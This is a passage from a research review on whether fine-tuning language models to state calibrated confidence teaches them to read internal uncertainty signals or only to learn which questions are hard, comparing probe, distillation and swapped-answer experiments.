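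A low CKA can mislead as well. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers altered hidden states to produce a chosen CKA while barely changing the networks' behaviour. So the late-layer change in the marker model doesn't prove that it gained a new representation of uncertainty, and the confidence model may have gained one even though its CKA stayed near 1. The confidence result does rule out a large reorganisation of the hidden states at the positions that Guo and colleagues measured. Rescaling, learned difficulty, a readout change or a representational change confined to a few small components would all leave CKA near 1.

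The other evidence for sharpening is also indirect. When Guo and colleagues replaced a hidden state at the confidence number, the output barely changed, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning had a larger effect. They call this suggestive evidence that the model forms its confidence as it reasons. But replacing a state during the reasoning can also change the output by disrupting the argument, even if that state holds no information about confidence.

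In another analysis, features of the divergence between the two versions explained about half of the variation across examples in how much the stated confidence changed. The stated confidence therefore changed by different amounts on different answers, which is consistent with learned difficulty, a readout change or a representational change. The analysis did not cover whether the new confidence was closer to the truth.

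Guo and colleagues also prove that, in their approximation, training can change how likely a response is but can't create one that the original model had no chance of writing. This supports the idea of an existing confidence structure less than it may seem to, because a softmax gives every token some probability, so the original model could already have written any number after any answer. The theorem also doesn't limit what the hidden states can come to represent, since it concerns only which texts are possible.

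### Probing both versions on the same answers

Comparing probes trained on the original and fine-tuned models would test the sharpening account directly, but Guo and colleagues did not do this for stated confidence. A probe they trained on the marker model predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.74 in the middle layers, but they did not train a matching probe on the original model.

Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's hidden states for 3,000 TriviaQA questions at every layer and several positions. For each layer and position, they fitted one probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict the stated confidence, then tested both on held-out questions. Researchers could repeat this on a model before and after confidence training. Unlike CKA, a probe can put a large weight on a direction with very little variance.

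Both versions of the model would need to be tested on the same answers, because a probe could also improve if training only made the model's errors easier to spot. Suppose the original model wrote all the answers, and the best probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.78, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.60. After training, stated confidence on the same answers reaches 0.76. If the best probe stays at 0.78, the model has learned to report information that its hidden states already contained. The hidden states have become more informative if the best probe rises to 0.86, including among questions of similar difficulty. Repeating the test on answers written by the trained model would show whether the result depends on which version wrote them.

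Searching many positions would also help, since training can change where information appears. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared versions of the open model Qwen after different kinds of training and tracked the probabilities they gave to their own tokens while reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, these probabilities were higher in correct solutions than in incorrect ones through most of the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, they did little to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions early on, but their average over the whole solution separated the two well. A study that looked only at the start and one that looked only at the end would have reached opposite conclusions about which training made the model's confidence more informative.

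An experiment without fine-tuning suggests how much a readout change could achieve. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept all the weights of Qwen3-4B fixed. The model solved mathematics problems and then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was confident. It said "yes" 97.5% of the time. A probe at layer 18 read the hidden state just before this reply and estimated whether a confident answer was wrong. If the estimate was at least 0.5, the method strengthened or weakened the 128 attention heads in the next four layers, using one fitted coefficient per head.

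The AUROC of the model's probability of "yes" rose from 0.665 to 0.903, and ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117. The method changed 82% of the "yes" replies for wrong answers to "no", along with 11% of the replies for right answers. In Gemma3-4B, AUROC rose much less, from 0.768 to 0.817. The solutions stayed the same, so the information behind the gain was already present at layer 18. But the link from that information to "yes" or "no" came from outside the model, through a probe trained on labelled answers. A better readout is therefore enough for a large gain, but it remains unclear whether fine-tuning works the same way.

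Knowing which weights changed doesn't show what the change does, either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained open models to judge whether they could answer a question. It used a version of d′ to measure how well these judgments separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. Qwen2.5-3B reached 1.02, higher than any of the proprietary models tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 0.68. By swapping weights between the original and trained models, the paper traced the gains to a small subset of the weights. These weights could connect an existing signal to the reply, but they could equally well detect a type of question.

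### From delegation to confidence reports

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to making the missing comparison. It proposes that Llama-3.1-8B already contains structure for weak self-evaluation, and that training connects this structure to what the model reports and decides.

The study uses two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence in answering a multiple-choice question. In a separate run it answers the question directly, and the researchers use its probabilities for the options to measure its uncertainty. They check how well the stated confidence matches that uncertainty. In the Delegate Game, whose format comes from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), the model either answers a question or passes it to someone else.

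The pre-trained model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance before any training on these tasks. The match improved after instruction tuning and again after LoRA fine-tuning. Training on the Delegate Game alone also improved the confidence reports, although its only labels were "answer" and "delegate".

This transfer makes it less likely that the model only learned to rescale its confidence numbers, since the delegation training included none. Something that both tasks use must have changed. It could be the model's access to its own uncertainty or its knowledge of which questions are hard. Knowing which questions are hard would help the model decide both when to delegate and when to state low confidence.

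After training, the researchers could recover more of the direct answer's uncertainty from the hidden states in which the model prepares its confidence report. The directions for stated confidence in these states aligned with the directions for certainty about the answer. Intervening along the relevant directions changed the reported confidence but mostly preserved the accuracy of the answers.

The uncertainty becomes easier to recover with training, which is best understood as a change in how the model reads it out. When the model answers directly, its last hidden state determines the probabilities of all the options, so that state contains the full uncertainty both before and after training. Training increases how much of this information also reaches the confidence report, which the model produces in a different run. This is consistent with the study's conclusion, which is only that training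 routes internal signals into reports and decisions.

Miao and Ungar found almost perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence, using a probe that predicted whether the model would be right. The directions in the ICML study aligned, but that study measured the model's certainty, which can be high even when the model is wrong. Training a model to report its uncertainty faithfully therefore improves calibration only to the extent that the model is more uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong.

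*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, a companion study of a larger model, found a similar structure in an instruction-tuned Llama. Directions associated with uncertainty over the answer options carried over to other question sets, to stated confidence and to delegation. Adding these directions to the hidden states changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and more selective effects, so the model probably has other ways to reach the same decision. If that also holds after confidence training, removing a direction the model uses could leave the gain intact, so an intact gain would be weak evidence against a readout change.

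### What ordinary post-training preserves

After pre-training, most models go through several kinds of further training, together called post-training. Researchers have studied the effect of post-training on representations of truth more closely than the effect of confidence training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model simple true and false statements, such as one placing a city in a country, and subtracted its average hidden state for the false statements from its average for the true ones. They used the resulting truth direction as a probe on a subject they had left out when computing it.

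The table gives the accuracy of these probes on Llama, in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy when the direction from the pre-trained model is applied to the instruction-tuned model.

| Statements about | Pre-trained, own direction | Instruction-tuned, own direction | Instruction-tuned, pre-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
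| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The old direction works about as well as the new one, including for steering. Adding it to the instruction-tuned model's hidden states flipped the model's judgments between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the model's own direction did.

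Instruction tuning can preserve a direction while making the states along it easier to separate. The direction found in the pre-trained model classified 81.1% of statements about cities correctly in that model and 95.9% in the instruction-tuned one. This could mean that a simple probe can extract more information after tuning, as a representational change would allow. But on the other five subjects the difference was between −0.7 and 3.8 points, so the effect isn't general.

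Du and colleagues also found a direction for refusing harmful requests, which post-training did not preserve. Removing the instruction-tuned Llama's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the pre-trained model's direction left them at 95%. Their method can therefore detect when training has replaced a direction, which makes their result for truth more meaningful.

Du and colleagues had less success in explaining changes in confidence, which they measured by token probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that these probabilities become more concentrated at each stage of post-training, including on wrong answers. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that make token probabilities more or less concentrated without changing their order. They found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights,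 before and after post-training, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference. However, they compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons fired, and earlier layers could activate the same neurons differently after training.

Evidence about truth directions also applies only loosely to stated confidence. The statements used to test these directions are simple, clearly true or false, and written by someone else. A model could keep a stable truth direction for such statements and still have no reliable signal of its own errors on harder questions.

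Training can also change how a model uses a direction while leaving the direction itself largely intact. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) followed a fact-checking model through four stages of training and found a direction for the social status of the person who had posted a claim. This direction stayed largely the same, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. In the pre-trained model, it pointed partly away from the direction for "false", and the model was more lenient towards lower-status posters. Supervised fine-tuning removed that opposition and reversed the bias. Confidence training would have a similar effect if it changed only the readout.

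In other cases, training improves both the information a probe can find and the model's use of it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B kept track of information within a prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953, and the model's failures to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. The rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the model's own rose from 0.367 to 0.667. Later training stages made little difference. The researchers fitted a new probe at each stage and caution that the comparison doesn't show when the underlying representation formed.

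The same study found that a related model's recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on computer code, while probe accuracy showed no clear trend. If a model can stop using information that a probe can still detect, confidence training could plausibly make a model start or resume using such information without adding any.

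## What is learned when a model is trained on readings of its own hidden states or samples?

If a model's hidden states already separate its right answers from its wrong ones, researchers can use that information as a training target. They take a signal from the model, such as a probe's score or the agreement among repeated samples, convert it into a confidence, and fine-tune the model to state that confidence. They then test what the model can state without the probe or the samples. The target can also be in words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) add hedges to a model's own sampled answers to reflect how much those answers vary, and aim to leave the answers otherwise unchanged.

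This design seems well suited to producing a readout change. A fitted probe's score is σ(w·h + b), so all its information about an answer comes from the hidden state h. But instead of reading h, a model trained to state the score could learn which questions tend to get low scores, such as those about minor prizes, and this would be learned difficulty.

### From a probe's score to a stated number

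Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, call their version Probe-SD, for probe-guided self-distillation. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which wrote out their reasoning, then an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The method has four steps:

1. **Probe.** The model answers 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. A linear probe learns to predict whether each answer is right from the hidden state just before the answer, when the reasoning is finished. For Qwen, the researchers chose layer 24 of 40.
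2. **Relabelling.** The model answers 15,000 training questions 20 times each, and the probe scores every response. A program then overwrites the stated confidence with the probe's score, both after the answer and wherever the reasoning mentions it.
3. **Coherence filter.** Relabelling can leave "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, therefore rates how well the wording fits the new number. The researchers keep one top-rated response per question, starting the search with those whose scores are closest to the question's average.
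4. **Training.** They fine-tune all the weights on 10,000 of the remaining responses. For Qwen, errors in the final confidence number count three times as much as errors in other tokens.

One question was which British city was the first to be European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen answered York with a confidence of 85. The program changed the confidence to 66 but left the answer as York, although the correct answer is Glasgow. The training data therefore teach the model to give the same answer with a different confidence.

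Xi and colleagues tested the trained models on new TriviaQA questions and on three other sets of factual questions. The table gives the results for Qwen, with scores for the other three sets averaged.

| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
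| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |
| Trained without relabelling | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Trained on success rates | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on agreement among answers | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Probe-SD lowers ECE on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.024, but this is weak evidence by itself because rescaling the original confidence scores lowers it further. The rise in AUROC from 0.825 to 0.928 is better evidence, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking. Rescaling also works poorly on the other question sets, where its ECE is more than twice that of Probe-SD. Ministral improved similarly, with ECE falling from 0.247 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.634 to 0.140 on the other sets.

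The control model was trained without relabelling, on the same kind of responses with their original confidence numbers, and it stayed almost as overconfident as before. Its training, unlike Probe-SD's, also put no extra weight on the confidence number. But a Probe-SD model trained without the extra weight still reached an AUROC of 0.919 on TriviaQA, against the control's 0.814. These two models were equally accurate, so the gain comes from the new confidence numbers, not from better answers or further training alone.

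However, a model can make this kind of gain without a probe's scores. ConfTuner, which trains the model only on whether each answer was right, had a higher AUROC than Probe-SD on the other question sets, though a slightly higher ECE. The model may have learned to use the same signal, or it may have learned from the labels which questions are hard.

Probe-SD made the model's statements more consistent with each other. About a fifth of responses stated a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of these responses after ConfTuner training, compared with 0.1% after Probe-SD. But relabelling had written the same number in both places in every training example, so the researchers imposed this consistency. The model's confidences in competing answers to the same question also became more coherent, with their average sum falling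 from 2.29 to 1.38 after training. Lower confidence in every answer would reduce that sum even if nothing else had changed.

Xi and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning with a reward like RLCR's. After 437 steps, Qwen's average stated confidence was still above 0.9. They did little tuning, so this shows only that the reward didn't work easily for this model, not that it can't work.

### Why a less accurate label taught better

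One alternative training label was the model's success rate, the share of its 20 answers to a question that were right. It estimates how often the model will be right more accurately than the probe's score does. With ten samples per question, the typical error was 0.077 for the success rate and 0.187 for the average probe score. Yet the model trained on success rates was less well calibrated than the one trained on probe scores.

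To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained two models on hybrid targets. The first model's targets kept the success rates' ranking of the training examples but took their values from the probe's scores. This model's ECE on the other question sets was 0.233, no better than that of the model trained on the success rates themselves. The second model, trained on the probe's ranking with the success rates' values, had an ECE of 0.145. Most of the probe's advantage therefore comes from how it ranks the examples.

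Their explanation is that the probe's ranking is easier to learn. The probe can use only what the hidden state encodes, and the trained model has access to similar information. A success rate also reflects things the hidden state doesn't encode, which the model can only memorise question by question. The model's stated confidence correlated with its training labels at 0.92 when the labels were the probe's scores and at 0.86 when they were success rates, which supports this explanation.

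The difference was greatest on questions that the models almost never got right, where the model trained on success rates stated an average confidence of 0.29 and the Probe-SD model stated 0.22. These questions accounted for 92% of the gap in Brier score between the success-rate model and the hybrid with the probe's ranking.

Probe scores can also be easy to learn as labels because a linear probe tends to give similar scores to questions with similar hidden states. If a model knows one obscure prizewinner out of ten, its success rate is 1 on that question and 0 on the other nine, but the probe may give all ten a low score. A model can match those scores by recognising obscure prizes. The ease of learning is therefore equally compatible with the model learning which kinds of question are difficult and with it learning to report information already in its hidden states.

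Better labels can help even when the language model doesn't change. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained a probe on hidden states from after a model had answered, then trained a simple regression to predict the probe's scores using hidden states from before the answer. The five language models were not trained, so their hidden states stayed the same. The table compares the regression with a probe trained on the same pre-answer hidden states but with right-or-wrong labels.

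| Questions | AUROC, early probe | AUROC, regression on the later probe's scores | AUROC, later probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The regression's only information about which answer the model will give comes from the early hidden state. Training it on the later probe's scores still helps, probably because graded scores are less noisy than right-or-wrong labels. This could also explain some of the benefit of Probe-SD. Kale also found that the regression transferred poorly between domains, for example from factual recall to mathematics.

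### Knowing the question or knowing the answer

The probe in Probe-SD is much better at identifying which questions the model can answer than which of its answers to a question is right. Its AUROC is 0.948 over all TriviaQA answers, but 0.743 among answers to the same question. Over all four question sets, the same-question AUROC is only 0.650, close to the 0.637 obtained by scoring each answer by the share of samples that gave it. When Xi and colleagues drew 32 answers per TriviaQA question and picked the one with the highest probe score, 77.8% were right, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions.

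The coherence filter removed most of the little that the probe detected about individual answers. It favoured responses with scores close to the question's average, so Qwen's training labels differed from those averages by a mean of only 2.5 points. Xi and colleagues also trained a version that labelled every response with its question's average. For Qwen, this version did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.012 on TriviaQA and 0.099 on the other sets. For Ministral, whose filtered labels had stayed further from the averages, ECE on the other sets fell from 0.140 to 0.089. Labels that carry no information about the particular answer can therefore produce the whole gain.

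The trained model's confidence still depends partly on the answer. Out of 16 answers to each TriviaQA question, the one with the highest stated confidence was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a single answer. The most common answer did better, at 78.6%, so the model may just be more confident in the answers it gives most often.

Labels for whole questions don't rule out self-knowledge, but the experiment can't show that the model learned to detect errors in particular answers. The trained model's failures also suggest that it may not have. In a version with multiple-choice questions, Xi and colleagues presented the options in four different orders. When the trained model chose the same wrong answer every time, it still stated an average confidence of 0.69. The original model had stated 0.89 for its own consistent errors, and the probe had given them 0.67. The trained model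 thus acquired the probe's difficulty in recognizing consistent errors along with its skill.

Some of what the Probe-SD model learned applied beyond trivia. On competition mathematics, which it was not trained on, it had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.718 for the control without relabelling. It could have learned general signs of difficulty, such as long or hesitant reasoning. Those signs explain only part of the probe's success on TriviaQA, where a classifier using response length, hesitations, stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.858.

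The researchers also trained a different model from the one they probed. They took the hidden states from the post-trained version of Qwen but fine-tuned the base version, which has had only pre-training. The base model can't have learned to read the other model's hidden states, so it must have had a similar signal of its own or learned to predict the scores from the text. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation assumes the two versions share the relevant representation. This is plausible, since Du and colleagues found that truth directions for simple statements survive post-training, but the probe may be reading something else.

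The researchers also fine-tuned the post-trained version on the same data. Its AUROC was 0.926 on TriviaQA and 0.774 on the other sets, almost the same as when training started from the base model, so the choice of starting point doesn't explain the gain. This second comparison is better for studying whether a model learned to report its own signal, but researchers would still need to test whether the trained model's stated confidence depends on the direction the probe used.

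### A planned test that failed

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) used samples instead of a probe to train the small model Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli preregistered the method and the success criteria. On 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions before training, the model was right 57.2% of the time but gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while six probes at different layers and positions scored between 0.619 and 0.837, so a better readout could have improved it substantially.

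The targets came from the model's answers to 2,000 other questions, each asked ten times. The target was 5% if none of the ten answers was right and 95% if all were. These targets are success rates, like those that Xi and colleagues used for comparison, and computing them requires an answer key. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but a model that makes the same mistake ten times is perfectly consistent and would still get a target of 5%.

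The plan was to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most of them with a confidence target of 95%. The model learned to state high confidence for nearly everything. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project was supposed to stop at that point.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back and trained again, and AUROC rose to 0.774. He labels the result exploratory because he made the change after seeing the failure and tested it on one model with one training run. But his diagnosis of the failure is convincing, since a model can't learn when to state low confidence from examples that almost never contain it.

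The new confidence took only two values in practice:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

These figures give an ECE of about 0.18. The model separates right from wrong answers fairly well but is far too overconfident in both directions. The training data encouraged this because the model had got all ten answers right or all ten wrong on 85% of the training questions, so most targets were 95% or 5%. Within each of the two groups, the stated confidence can't rank one answer above another.

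Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. The drop was almost the same as in the first run, which used only questions the model usually got right, so learning wrong answers probably didn't cause it. The drop also means that the AUROCs before and after training were computed on different sets of answers. The trained model's AUROC of 0.774 is still below the 0.837 of the best probe on the original model. That is consistent with a readout change, but also with the model having learned which questions are hard, because the probe itself may have mostly detected difficulty.

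### What shuffled targets rule out

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same questions and answers but randomly reassigned the confidence targets among them. Each number appeared just as often, but it no longer had anything to do with the question it was paired with. This copy fitted its training data about as well as the first copy did, so it could memorise the shuffled numbers, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501.

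The control rules out explanations that don't depend on which question gets which number. The gain can't come from practice with the format, from seeing more low numbers, or from fine-tuning making wrong answers easier to recognise, because any of these would also have helped the copy trained on shuffled numbers.

But shuffling also breaks the link between the numbers and difficulty, as it did in Sarfati and colleagues' control for probes. A model would therefore beat the shuffled copy whether it had learned to read an internal error signal or had learned only how difficult each subject is. Cacioli notes that his model may have learned surface features of the questions it always or never gets right.

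A stricter control would shuffle the targets only among questions with similar subjects and similar difficulty for other models. This would preserve the average target for each kind of question but remove any information specific to individual questions. If a model trained on the shuffled targets did as well as one trained on the real targets, learning how difficult each kind of question is would be enough to explain the gain. If it did worse, the real targets must have taught the model something more specific than that.

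The shuffled control was also less informative on MMLU, because the grading program could parse only 66 of the shuffled copy's 498 responses. The shuffled copy's AUROC was 0.523, while that of the model trained on real targets rose from 0.535 to 0.616. That model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, far more than 2,000 trivia questions could plausibly teach. Cacioli suggests, as one explanation, that the model had started to answer in a more suitable format.

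### Probe targets across eight models

In a second study, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli replaced the success rates with probe scores. These targets are graded, which avoids most of the pressure towards two values. He trained eight models of 7 to 72 billion weights with LoRA. In models of up to 32 billion weights, the trained confidence recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Llama 8B reached an average AUROC of 0.836 over six training runs. The model with 70 billion weights needed two stages of training, which closed 66% of the gap. That figure was calculated from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not from the number the model wrote.

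A result above 100% is not enough to show that training added information to the hidden states, because the comparison is with one linear probe, and a better probe might have found more in the original model.

The study also patched hidden states at the position where the model gives its confidence. Patching there had 91% of the expected effect in one direction and 89% in the other, while patching in the middle of the question had none. The effect grew steadily with depth, and 83% of the answers stayed the same. Cacioli takes this as evidence that training repaired the route from an existing signal to the stated number. But the late hidden states at that position determine the number whatever the model has learned, so the effect would also be strong and grow with depth under rescaling or learned difficulty. The patching locates the change but doesn't identify what information the number now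 depends on.

### Token probabilities as the target

Researchers need an answer key to calculate success rates or train a probe. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, avoided this need by training the model to state the probability it gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question. They copied each response and replaced the stated confidence in the copy with this probability. They then trained the model to favour the copy using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other.

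| Model | Average gap between stated confidence and token probability, before | After | Rank correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.0 points | 48.9 points | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 points | 44.0 points | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Only Gemma improved, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of its gain came from stating high numbers even more often. Most of Gemma's token probabilities were already between 90 and 100%, so a model that always stated 95% would come close to them. In Mistral and Llama, stated confidence and token probabilities moved further apart. Mistral began stating 40 to 50% for most questions, while its token probabilities rose.

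This failure shows that a model can fail to learn to report a signal even when the signal is its own. The whole design also has a problem, because the targets come from the model before training, and training can change the signal they describe. Even a model that reproduced its targets perfectly could be reporting its old token probabilities instead of its current ones.

Training on confidence can also change how a model reasons. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on confidence labels without guidance on how to reason. When their confidence was low, they began to write longer answers with phrases such as "recalculate". As with the written analysis in RLCR, the stated confidence may then be better calibrated because it depends on what the model has written, without any new connection to the hidden state that the probe read.

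## Does trained confidence come from the model's own state or from knowledge of which questions are hard?

A model that is strong in science and weak in history can improve its calibration by lowering its confidence on every history question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls this question-awareness. A self-aware model would instead recognise which history questions it can answer. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment in which they would produce different results.

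### Training on swapped answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They trained six LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. In one version, they froze the model and trained a small neural network on its last-layer hidden states. In another, they also trained LoRA matrices inside the model. A third version also used LoRA, but had the model choose between two tokens meaning "no" and "yes".

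On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the frozen version did better than methods without training. When the researchers removed the options and the models had to write their own answers, only LoRA with the yes-or-no prompt did well. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that good confidence estimates require changing the model's hidden states.

That conclusion is compatible with a readout change, because the frozen version used only the last layer and LoRA could have carried a signal from the middle layers to the last one.

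To test whether the gain came from learning which questions are hard, the researchers kept the questions and the labels but replaced the models' answers with wrong options. Even the answers labeled "right" were now wrong, so the training data could teach a model only which questions models usually answer correctly. A model trained on this data did about as well as the frozen version, but much worse than the model trained on the original answers. Learning which questions are hard therefore explains a good part of the gain, but not all of it.

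The rest does not have to come from the model's knowledge of its own state. A model can use what it knows about a subject to judge an answer, whoever wrote the answer. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. Sentence embeddings, which are vectors a separate model computes to summarise a text, also did about as well as LLaMA's and Mistral's frozen hidden states.

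### What trained confidence follows

A model that gives its confidence before it answers has no answer to check. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Nicolas Yax, Stefano Palminteri and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions; and a program that generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five sets of questions.

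The training target, as mentioned earlier, was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which the researchers call its accuracy on that question. They also computed its output consistency C, the measure of concentration introduced earlier. They then added LoRA matrices and a linear probe on the last hidden state h, and trained both to minimise

loss = √[mean of (confidence − accuracy)²], where confidence = σ(v·h)

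and v is the probe's list of weights. They kept whole topics out of training. The models trained on medical questions, for example, saw none about ophthalmology, physiology or skin.

On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose for every model on every set of questions. The average rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but as noted earlier, the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from a probe's readings. Yax and colleagues chose the written baseline because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. But they could have trained a probe on the frozen model to show how much of the 0.73 was available without LoRA. They also gave instruction-tuned models plain text without the usual chat format, which may have made the written percentages worse.

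The trained network can also no longer answer questions, because the LoRA matrices are used only to predict accuracy. It therefore predicts the accuracy of a different network, the original model, whose weights it still contains. A chatbot that both answers and states its confidence would have to do both with one set of weights or switch between two sets.

The correlations of the trained confidence are more informative because they show what it corresponds to. The table gives them for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the four-option questions. The researchers also retrained every model with the probe halfway up the network, and the table includes those results.

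| Held-out questions | Position of probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | End | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medical | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | End | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On medical questions and MMLU-Pro, confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of a model's answers (how concentrated they were) than with their accuracy, although training rewarded only accuracy. Averaged over the ten models, confidence's correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency on these three sets, but 0.27 higher on the two arithmetic sets.

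The model computes the option probabilities from its last hidden state, but the probe at the end probably doesn't just copy them, because the probe in the middle favoured consistency by about as much on medical and MMLU-Pro questions. The middle probe predicted accuracy less well overall, with an average correlation of 0.55.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Yax and colleagues explain the difference between subjects by how close the test questions are to the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems were multiplications by a single digit, and training included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with a single digit. Ophthalmology is further from the other medical topics. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and MMLU-Pro questions, confidence followed consistency too.

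They also measured the distance from each of the 38,581 test questions to the 100 most similar training questions, using sentence embeddings. For each question they computed

Δe = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

which is negative if confidence is closer to accuracy and positive if it is closer to consistency. Δe rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.49.

But 24,000 of the test questions, or 62%, are arithmetic, so distance and subject are hard to separate. With the probe in the middle of the network, models no longer tracked accuracy much better than consistency on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Most of the relationship may therefore come from something specific to arithmetic.

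On medical and MMLU-Pro questions, confidence followed consistency early in training, both on the training questions and on held-out topics. With further training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on the held-out topics. The models had apparently memorised how well they did on individual questions, which does not help with new ones.

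Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking first-person metacognition because it relies on a property of the model's own state. They call accuracy tracking third-person metacognition because the model learns from its record how well it does on certain questions, as an outside observer could.

The third-person label fits the memorised medical questions better than the arithmetic problems. The wrong options in the arithmetic problems generally share the first and last digits of the right answer, so a rough estimate can't rule them out. To detect when the original model strongly favours a wrong product, the trained network must either recognise a pattern in that model's errors or compute the right product. The experiments don't rule out the possibility that training on 108,000 problems taught it some multiplication. That would be a representational change, and it would also explain why accuracy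 tracking needs the later layers.

These results also don't establish that the model tracks its consistency by using its own internal state, because the researchers didn't train a second model to predict the first one's confidence or consistency. If a second model predicted them equally well, the signal would be something that many models share, such as how obscure a question is. Still, the correlation of 0.94 on unseen topics is high for a prediction based on subject matter alone, so the network may compute its answer and detect how concentrated it is.

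### Why firmly held errors escape

Following consistency is close to the best a model can do if it can't tell its true beliefs from its false ones. Suppose a question has M options, and the model gives its favourite probability m and divides the rest equally among the other M − 1. If its favourite is right in a share q of such cases, its average accuracy is

q·m + (1 − q)·(1 − m)/(M − 1)

and training with squared error pushes its confidence towards this average. Take four options, m = 0.97 and q = 0.8. The average is 0.778, so the model should report about 0.78 on all these questions. Its actual accuracy is 0.97 on four fifths of them and 0.01 on the rest.

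The formula also explains why, in the medical results, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, although it scored far below that on many questions. If q is at least 1/M, the average can't fall below 1/M, whatever the value of m. The model could predict a lower accuracy only if it had evidence that its favourite option was less likely to be correct than a random guess.

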